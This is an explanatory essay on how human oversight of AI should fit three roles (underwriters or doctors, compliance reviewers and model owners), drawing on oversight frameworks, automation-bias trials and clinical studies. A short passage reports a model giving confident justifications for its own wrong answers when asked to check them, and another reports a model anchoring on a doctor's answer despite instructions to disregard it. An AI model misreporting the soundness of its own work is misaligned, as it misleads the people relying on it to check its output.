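# Matching AI oversight to the human's role: domain experts, policy reviewers and system owners

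## Three human roles and three ways for AI to work with them

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as assigned work in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Companies, hospitals and public bodies rely on it as a safeguard where a system's mistakes could deprive someone of a loan, a job or a correct diagnosis. Many call it having "a human in the loop", but that phrase covers several quite different jobs, and a way of working with AI that suits one may work badly for another.

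A hypothetical lender handles 1,000 loan applications a day with the help of an AI model. Its underwriter decides on difficult applications, its compliance reviewer checks applications against the lender's written policy, and its model owner is accountable for how the model performs. The lender calls each of them "the human in the loop". Real lenders already automate on this scale. Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that works with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart.

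Suppose a supplier of income data starts to report freelance earnings a month late. The model now declines 30 applicants a day it would have approved before, and approvals fall from about 600 a day to 570. If the underwriter reads 20 randomly chosen files a day, they will see fewer than one of these 30 on average, and the decision will look reasonable because the recorded income is low. The compliance reviewer finds nothing wrong either, because all 30 applicants have recorded incomes below the policy's minimum.

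The model owner can notice the shortfall, but it takes a few days. If applications are independent of each other and their mix is steady, the daily count of approvals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 (√(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4)), so a single day that is 30 short is weak evidence of a problem. After five days at 30 short a day, the total shortfall is 150 and the standard deviation is only about 35, which gives the owner good reason to look for a cause.

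The model owner misses things too. An applicant just back from parental leave may show half a normal year's income. An underwriter will recognise that in a minute, but one application in 1,000 doesn't noticeably change any chart the owner watches. A sound loan may also lack a document that the policy requires, which only the compliance reviewer looks for. The underwriter looks at a case, the compliance reviewer at a rule applied to a case, and the model owner at the pattern over all cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes part of this split: technical teams may judge correctness by population-wide statistics, while domain or business staff may ask whether an individual outcome crosses a threshold that matters to operations.

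### The roles and the arrangements

A **domain expert**, such as a doctor or loan underwriter, judges individual cases using professional knowledge that no written rule fully captures. A **policy reviewer**, such as a compliance officer or content moderator, decides whether a case meets a written rule. The roles differ in how much a written rule decides the case, so a job title doesn't always show which role someone has. An underwriter who works from a fixed table of income and debt limits is a policy reviewer in practice, while a content moderator reviewing satire that the rules don't cover needs something closer to expert judgement.

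A **system owner** is answerable for how an AI system behaves across all its cases over time, and has the power to change or stop it. Two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, described such a role in their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models, and a third, the FDIC, later adopted that guidance (FDIC, 2024). Its "model owner" had ultimate accountability for a model's use and performance, while separate control staff had authority to restrict the model's use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that document and dropped the title "model owner" (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*), but supervisors still want banks to settle which individuals are responsible for each key activity. The revised guidance does not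 cover generative AI or AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

Much of a system owner's work concerns **drift**, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the correctness of its outputs. The late freelance earnings are an example of drift in the inputs. Drift can also start outside the system. The Federal Reserve lists changes in products, clients and market conditions among the reasons to keep monitoring a model after launch.

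The three ways of dividing work between person and machine are as follows.

- In **expert support**, the expert does the work and the AI adds information, a second opinion or a warning. The underwriter reads the file and decides; the software might point out that two payslips name different employers.
- In **decision preparation**, the AI does the work up to a set point, where a person must decide before anything takes effect. The software collects the documents, places each beside the clause of the policy it bears on, and stops until the compliance reviewer decides.
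- In **supervised operation**, the AI acts by itself while a person watches its overall behaviour and can intervene. Routine applications go through unread, and the model owner follows approval rates, defaults and complaints.

The proposal is to support experts, prepare decisions for reviewers, and let systems run under their owners' supervision. Nobody has fully written down what an expert knows, so nobody can fully specify in advance what a finished case should contain, and a ready-made answer may crowd out the judgement the lender is paying for. Reviewers apply written rules that define what evidence counts, so the software can prepare a decision for them and has a clear point at which to stop. An owner who had to approve every case would spend the day on individual files, where drift is hardest to see.

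These reasons don't always hold. If the model is more accurate than the underwriter, keeping the underwriter in charge makes decisions less accurate, and if the policy is vague, the software has little to base its preparation on. The three-way match is a working scheme, not an established theory, and there are other ways to choose an arrangement, such as by the stakes of the decision.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also starts from the person's role, defining five levels by what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper holds the model, its tools and the request constant and varies only the division of labour. When asked about the economic impact of generative AI, the agent at the lowest level suggests search queries while the user plans the research. At the middle level, the agent drafts the plan and the user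 comments on it, but may have no way to take over. Designers can therefore choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. The paper recommends the lowest level for high-stakes work that needs much expertise, which is consistent with giving experts support. But it treats the user as the person who makes the request, whereas a compliance reviewer or model owner may never have asked the AI for anything.

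### Real-time, systemic and compliance layers

The closest published framework is that of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar. They separate a task from the oversight of that task. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under, and the oversight layer contains the people whose assigned job is to watch all this and step in. They then divide oversight into at least three layers:

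- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with behaviour over many cases. A system designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

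Their hiring example applies all three layers to one system. Applicants record video answers to interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager checks sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant and can ignore the score. A technician monitors whether scores shift for particular groups and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness problem, and they can also stop the module and suggest repairs. Writing all this down exposed a weakness in the set-up. Two people were formally designated as overseers, so each could assume the other was responsible.

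The system owner fits the systemic layer well. The policy reviewer fits the compliance layer much less well than the name suggests. In the framework, a compliance officer checks whether the system and the organisation around it meet their obligations, whereas the lender's compliance reviewer checks whether one application meets one rule. A reviewer who blocks that application is intervening on a single output, which is part of the real-time layer.

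A domain expert can be both part of the task and an overseer of it. An underwriter who uses the model's score to reach a decision is part of the task, but is doing real-time oversight when they catch an error in the score. Gaube and colleagues allow for this because the layers in their framework contain roles, and one person can fill several. Their framework sets out who should monitor what and where each can intervene. The three-way match is an attempt to answer the further question of how the AI should share the work with an expert as opposed to a reviewer.

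### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" has meant different things in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the present usage to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses are used for further training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the meanings in a common way. A person in the loop approves each decision, which turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. A person on the loop monitors the system and handles exceptions, but becomes less vigilant over time. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, but learns of harm to individuals late.

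The prepositions in "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position, which is easy to argue about. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead use a causal test based on whether the process would produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but the person can prevent, change or override the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

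A well-known scale of automation levels illustrates the difference. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The scale treats this as a single step, but it reverses what happens when the human is away, because the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. A compulsory sign-off therefore counts as in the loop, however routine it has become.

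By this test, the lender's underwriter and compliance reviewer are in the loop for the cases that need their decision, and the model owner is on the loop. Baum and Laux also distinguish when a person on the loop acts: during operation, afterward through periodic review, or beforehand by setting limits on what the system may do. An intervention counts as oversight during operation if it can still stop the output in question. For example, if the lender releases each day's decisions at 6 p.m. unless the owner objects, a review at 5 p.m. is oversight during operation, even for an application the model scored at 9 a.m.

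Review after the event can be unrewarding. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who were followed for three months as they checked the logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. The tutors found the job repetitive and stayed unsure whether their comments mattered. They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer used the comments for only one update instead of feeding them into the assistant continuously. Eight tutors on one course can't establish a general rule, but a system owner whose changes take months to reach production is in a similar position.

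Practitioners often describe the move from in the loop to on the loop as gradual. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) spoke of building up confidence and then incrementally releasing the human. At the lender, the move can be both gradual and a difference in kind. The lender might let the model approve loans under $2,000 by itself, then loans under $5,000. This is a gradual change for the business as a whole, but an abrupt one for each loan that falls under the new limit, because its approval no longer waits for a person.

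In Baum and Laux's terms, oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, so someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and clicking alone doesn't make them its overseer. This is a fair warning about rubber-stamping, but as a definition it would exclude most of what the underwriter and the compliance reviewer do. The wider definition from Gaube and colleagues is therefore more useful for comparing all three roles. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both positions, but they worry that running a process weakens the critical distance needed to oversee it. One of their remedies is to add an independent overseer at another level.

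### What an overseer needs

Having the right place in the process isn't enough to make a person's oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions for effectiveness from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk.

- **Knowledge of the situation** (they call it epistemic access): the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
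- **Power to change it** (causal power): the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none.
- **Self-control**: the person can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist overseer of university admissions could meet the other three conditions and make the outcome worse.

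All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair scoring. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper.

**Automation bias** can damage several of these conditions together. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Reliable systems make it more likely, because it is sensible to attend to something else when the machine is nearly always right. The overseer first loses knowledge of the case at hand. Sterz and colleagues suggest that after a long run without bad consequences, the habit can turn into a failure of self-control, or into intentions that no longer fit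 the job.

Self-control and fitting intentions mean much the same in every role. Knowledge and power differ a good deal, as they do at the lender:

| Role | Knowledge of the situation | Power to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert (underwriter) | The applicant's file and circumstances, and the kinds of case the model gets wrong | Authority and time to decide against the model's score |
| Policy reviewer (compliance reviewer) | The rule, the evidence for each of its conditions, and what is missing from the prepared case | Authority to refuse the case or send it back before anything takes effect |
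| System owner (model owner) | Trends in inputs, approvals, defaults and complaints, including differences between groups of applicants | Ability to change the model's limits, have it retrained, or stop it |

No single row is sufficient for the late freelance earnings. The underwriter can help the one applicant whose file comes up, but not the other 29 that day. The owner can repair the data feed but may never learn how the delay affected any particular person. The lender needs escalation, which means passing a case or problem to someone with more knowledge or authority. It also needs a record of each override, a human decision that replaces the AI's output in a case. The 2011 guidance, in the copy the FDIC publishes, told banks to analyse overrides. According to the guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's results, are often a sign that the model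 needs revision.

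## AI that extends a domain expert's judgement

When a lender's underwriter assesses an applicant who has just returned from parental leave, AI can contribute at different points. The software might show a predicted risk of default before the underwriter opens the file, or only after the underwriter has written down an opinion. It might also run in the background and alert the underwriter only if the decision looks like a mistake. These arrangements could lead to different errors even if the lender uses the same model in each.

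Whoever sets up expert support has to settle four things:

- **What the expert sees first.** This can be the case itself or the AI's opinion of it.
- **When the AI's output appears.** It can come before the expert has a view, after they have one, or just as they commit to it. Later than that is usually too late, because an underwriter who has already phoned the applicant with an approval will be reluctant to take it back.
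- **What form the output takes.** It can be an answer ("decline"), a piece of evidence ("these two payslips name different employers") or only a warning ("check the income figure").
- **Who writes the final judgement.** In expert support the expert does. If the software drafts the decision and the underwriter edits the draft, the arrangement is already close to decision preparation.

The form of the AI's output determines how easily the expert can check it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests this may be why AI has helped more with finding tumours on scans than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis suggested in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch.

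In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) use the heads-up display in aviation as an example of a tool that supplies evidence and leaves the judgement to the pilot. The display combines the plane's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot is already flying the plane, so doesn't suddenly have to take over if the display fails during a landing. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have had fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems.

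### The arithmetic of joint error

Suppose the AI gives an answer and the expert accepts or rejects it. How often the pair gets a case wrong depends on the AI's error rate *e*, the share *a* of its wrong answers that the expert accepts, and the share *r* of its right answers that the expert rejects.

Joint error = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

This assumes a decision with only two options, such as approve or decline, so rejecting a wrong answer always leaves the right one. With more options, the expert can replace one wrong answer with another, and the joint error will be higher.

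If an AI is wrong in 8% of cases, it gets 80 of 1,000 applications wrong and 920 right. An underwriter who accepts 70% of the wrong answers and rejects 3% of the right ones lets 56 errors through and adds about 28 more. The joint error rate is then 8.4%, so the lender would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone. If the underwriter accepts only 40% of the wrong answers, the joint error rate falls to 6.0%. The joint error rate equals the AI's own when the underwriter accepts just under 66% of the wrong answers.

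| AI error | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70% | 3% | 8.4% |
| 8% | 40% | 3% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 40% | 6% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 2.9% |

It helps when experts can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Telling them to be more sceptical isn't enough, as the 6% row illustrates, because right answers are so much more common that a small rise in unjustified rejections can cancel a large fall in misplaced trust. If the AI's error rate is 2%, an underwriter who catches every mistake but rejects 3% of the right answers makes the result worse than accepting every answer would.

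The formula compares the pair with the AI alone, which may not be the relevant alternative. If the underwriter would get 12% of cases wrong without help, a joint error of 8.4% is still an improvement for a lender that isn't willing or allowed to let the model decide.

Experiments suggest that experts can accept AI suggestions at high rates, even when the suggestions are wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

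If we count every incorrect rating as an accepted suggestion, *a* is about 80% for inexperienced readers and 55% for very experienced ones. With the lender's other numbers unchanged, the joint error rates are 9.2% and 7.1%, so only the very experienced readers would improve on the AI. Both values of *a* are probably too high, because readers misread some mammograms even without AI help, and the AI in the experiment was wrong far more often than one in clinical use.

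### Which opinion comes first

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, experts gave estimates with and without an AI's recommendation. On average, the recommendation moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's (0.51, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure), and the effect was stronger under time pressure. An expert whose own estimate was 40 would typically answer about 50 if the AI recommended 60. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but not if it is much more or much less accurate.

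It therefore seems natural to make experts commit to a view before they see the AI's suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study that supports this. In the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judge skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

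A trial that compared the two orders directly had a less clear result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases in an hour, with help from a version of GPT-4 prompted to work as a diagnostic partner. Some doctors saw the AI's diagnoses first. Others answered using conventional resources, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them. In both groups, the AI could list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

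Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's output first and 82% when they answered first and then saw it. The answers they gave before seeing it averaged 75%. The gap between the two orders could easily be chance, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

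The two studies' findings can both be right. Seeing the AI's answer first probably makes experts accept more of its answers, both right and wrong, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. For example, it might raise acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 70% but cut rejection of right answers from 3% to 1%. Joint error would then be lower with the expert answering first if the AI is wrong 8% of the time (6.0% against 6.5%), but lower with the AI's answer shown first if it is wrong 4% of the time (3.8% against 4.5%). In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so deferring to it usually helped, though a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the AI made and the doctor accepted.

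When the expert answers first, the AI may anchor on the expert's answer. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first, even though the instructions told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and it may make the doctor more confident without good reason. A fairly simple remedy is to run the AI on the case alone, store its answer, and reveal it once the expert has committed to a view. An underwriter's notes, for example, would stay out of the prompt.

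The rest of the design may matter more than the order. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through the same written cases with or without ordinary access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A structured comparison of the two opinions may explain why the later trial went better. But far fewer of the later trial's participants were new to generative AI (8% against 32%), so the improvement can't all be attributed to the workflow.

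### Doctors given faulty advice

Average scores don't show what happens when the AI is wrong, so researchers have started to plant errors in its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

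Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which had errors in the faulty-advice group. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

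The 20-hour course didn't make doctors in the trial immune, but it may still have helped. The trial couldn't measure the course's effect because every participant had taken it.

A 2026 trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a countermeasure. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks. The second was a rating of its advice on the current case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

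Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 13.9. They received both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one worked. The formula does offer a reason to prefer the case-specific rating. A general accuracy figure can only change how much experts trust the AI overall. A rating of each answer can help them reject the wrong ones, but only if the other models don't make the same mistakes as the first.

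The trials are good evidence that trained doctors follow bad advice, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary practice. The errors were planted rather than natural, and they appeared in half the advised cases, a much higher rate than anyone would accept in a deployed system. Participants also knew that no patient would be hurt.

### A silent check in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried having the AI interrupt only when it suspects a mistake (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In the first version of its tool, AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

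Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. When a clinician finishes filling in an important field of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

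Small choices about timing made a large difference. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to reverse them. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda also had to loosen the threshold for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, because clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them.

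For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with clinicians who had the tool and 18,990 with clinicians who didn't. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

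Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together with the percentages, this implies that without the tool about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. About five in six diagnostic errors still occurred with the tool. A silent check would probably prevent fewer errors per visit among clinicians who make fewer errors to begin with.

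Installing the software made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the software invisibly for clinicians in a comparison group so that it could calculate the same figure for them. After a month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, discussed real examples and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers, and the rate fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red alert also dropped, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes.

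The evidence that patients did better is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. The raters judged written records, so some of the improvement may be better documentation of the same care. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, the study tested the tool in working clinics with real patients, unlike the trials with written cases.

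A silent check affects the error rate differently from an AI that gives an answer. The expert's own error rate is the baseline, which the check lowers by catching mistakes and raises whenever a false alarm leads the expert to change a correct decision. The check can also make experts less careful, because they may take its silence as reassurance. An underwriter who has learned that the software flags mismatched payslips may stop comparing payslips, and then a mismatch that the software misses will probably get through.

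### Breast screening

The largest randomised test of AI support for experts is the Swedish MASAI trial of mammography screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), one radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to inspect.

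The AI is used in two ways here. It gives experts evidence by marking an area of the scan, and it allocates their time by deciding how many of them read each scan. The trial tested both uses together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but the saving in work comes from sending most scans to one reader instead of two.

Sánchez reports that, in the earlier results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers isn't automatically better, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, and a system that finds more of those might still miss dangerous ones. One test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled round.

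*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that count for the trial's 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93 and reports fewer missed cancers. The count was lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and they did, but they didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

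The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI therefore caught more cancers without more false alarms and with far less reading. None of the trial's reports included data on deaths from breast cancer.

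Overall results can improve with AI even if readers miss more of the cancers that the software fails to flag. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK read 60 scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The set contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop won't carry over to routine screening, but the drop is a reason to look at those cancers separately.

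Another design avoids the problem by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists while they read. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes, two radiologists read each scan. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the scan went to a discussion meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers found this better than the conventional process. The AI works like an independent check, but it doesn't reduce the radiologists' workload because two of them still read every scan.

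### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Experts who are given an AI tool but no set way of using it will work out their own. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) gave 244 consultants access to GPT-4 and the same business problem, which was to recommend a brand and write a memo to persuade the chief executive. The researchers identified three styles of working with the AI from nearly 5,000 exchanges.

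- **Centaurs** (14%) kept control of both what to do and how to do it. They used the AI for selected jobs, such as learning about an unfamiliar industry or polishing their own text.
- **Cyborgs** (60%) worked with the AI on every part of the task. They gave it roles to play, challenged its answers and asked it to check its work.
- **Self-automators** (27%) gave the AI the data and instructions, then accepted what came back with few or no changes.

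Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote memos as persuasive as the centaurs', but the AI's output sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. When cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, it could produce a confident justification for a mistake, so asking the same model whether it is sure is a poor substitute for an independent check.

The styles also differed in what people learned. According to Candelon and colleagues, centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field but learned little about using AI. Cyborgs learned to use AI and kept up their professional knowledge by staying involved. Self-automators gained neither. For junior consultants, this is a failure to acquire skills, which is a different problem from losing them through deskilling.

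The consultants chose their own styles, so the study doesn't prove that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. More capable consultants may prefer to keep control. A single task also can't show what anyone will remember a year later. But the study does show that a manager learns little from being told that a consultant "used AI and reviewed the output", since that could describe all three styles. Counting how often people edit the AI's text doesn't identify the style either, because the count can be the same for a cyborg who accepts the tenth version and a self-automator who accepts the first.

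MIT Sloan reports that Kellogg recommends building some of the discipline into the software, for example by showing how uncertain an answer is or by asking people a few questions before they start a conversation with the AI. The lender could similarly have the underwriter enter a provisional decision and the main reason for it before seeing the model's output.

### When the AI is better than the expert

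This assumes that the expert has something to add. A good deal of evidence supports the objection that, when the AI is strong enough, the expert can only make things worse.

The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat that benchmark when the person was stronger and fall short of it when the AI was. They also tended to fall short on decisions and do better on creating content. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most predate the use of capable language models at work.

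In later research, the Penda and MASAI studies found benefits in live care compared with existing practice. A trial with 92 doctors, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, found that GPT-4 improved their performance on complex cases. These results fit the finding that people do better with AI than without it. They don't show that people with AI do better than a strong AI alone, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues they didn't.

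The most troubling later result concerns content, where the meta-analysis's findings had been more encouraging. In a Yale trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with one of 13 language models or without AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The strongest models working alone scored above 6, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about half a point.

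People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so better models didn't raise the quality of their work. They improved the output of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 on its own, but made the output of the strongest models worse. Better models did save time, and each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8%.

Participants did the task themselves with a chatbot rather than checking a finished answer, so this isn't quite a trial of human review. They also had little financial reason to aim for excellence, because a bonus doubled their earnings at a grade of 5 but a 6 or 7 earned nothing more. Most came from an online research platform and had no client or colleagues to answer to. Even so, the result matches the formula's prediction that when a good AI is paired with someone who can't recognise a good answer, the losses come from the right answers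 that person changes.

The gap may be wide in medicine too. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another comparison, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, although the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Models have improved since, so an arrangement that depends on the expert being more accurate than the AI with the same information will not work for long.

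Experts and AI tools often have different information. Autor and Manyika discuss a study in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of them. They often overrode the tool when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. The tool also lacked the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use to interpret a scan. A test that supplies all the relevant information doesn't measure what experts contribute by knowing things the tool doesn't.

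An underwriter who has information the model lacks can prevent many of its errors. Suppose a lender's model is wrong on only 2% of applications when the file contains everything that matters. In 50 of every 1,000 applications, however, the right decision depends on something missing from the file, such as a period of parental leave, and the model gets all of these wrong. It then makes 69 errors per 1,000 (50, plus 2% of the other 950). An underwriter who corrects 40 of the 50 and leaves everything else alone reduces the total to 29. If the same underwriter also second-guesses the other applications, catching none of the model's mistakes and rejecting 3% of its right answers, the total rises to 57. The underwriter should therefore override the model mainly when they have relevant information that isn't in the file.

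This reply weakens as the AI gets access to more information. Once the underwriter types "on parental leave until March" into the file, the model can use it, and the remaining reason to employ a person is to find things out. AI may become good at that as well. Medical Economics also reports a comparison in which an AI received more favourable ratings than doctors for drawing out patients' complaints (97% against 50%) and taking a medical history (85% against 50%). Knowledge that the expert can't easily put into words will remain an advantage for longer, but it is also the hardest kind to verify.

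Experts have a more lasting role in decisions that depend on values. A patient's choice between a treatment that may extend life and one with milder side effects has no single correct answer, so the AI's error rate doesn't settle it. The values that count are mostly the patient's, and the doctor helps work out what they are and what each option would mean for this person. A loan officer has less freedom because the lender has usually already decided how much risk to take.

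The last part of the reply concerns responsibility. A patient or applicant can ask a named professional to explain a decision and put it right, whereas Sánchez notes that responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread among its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. This is a reason to keep a person accountable, but accountability doesn't improve that person's judgement. An accountable expert who can't tell when the AI is wrong is approving its output without being able to check it.

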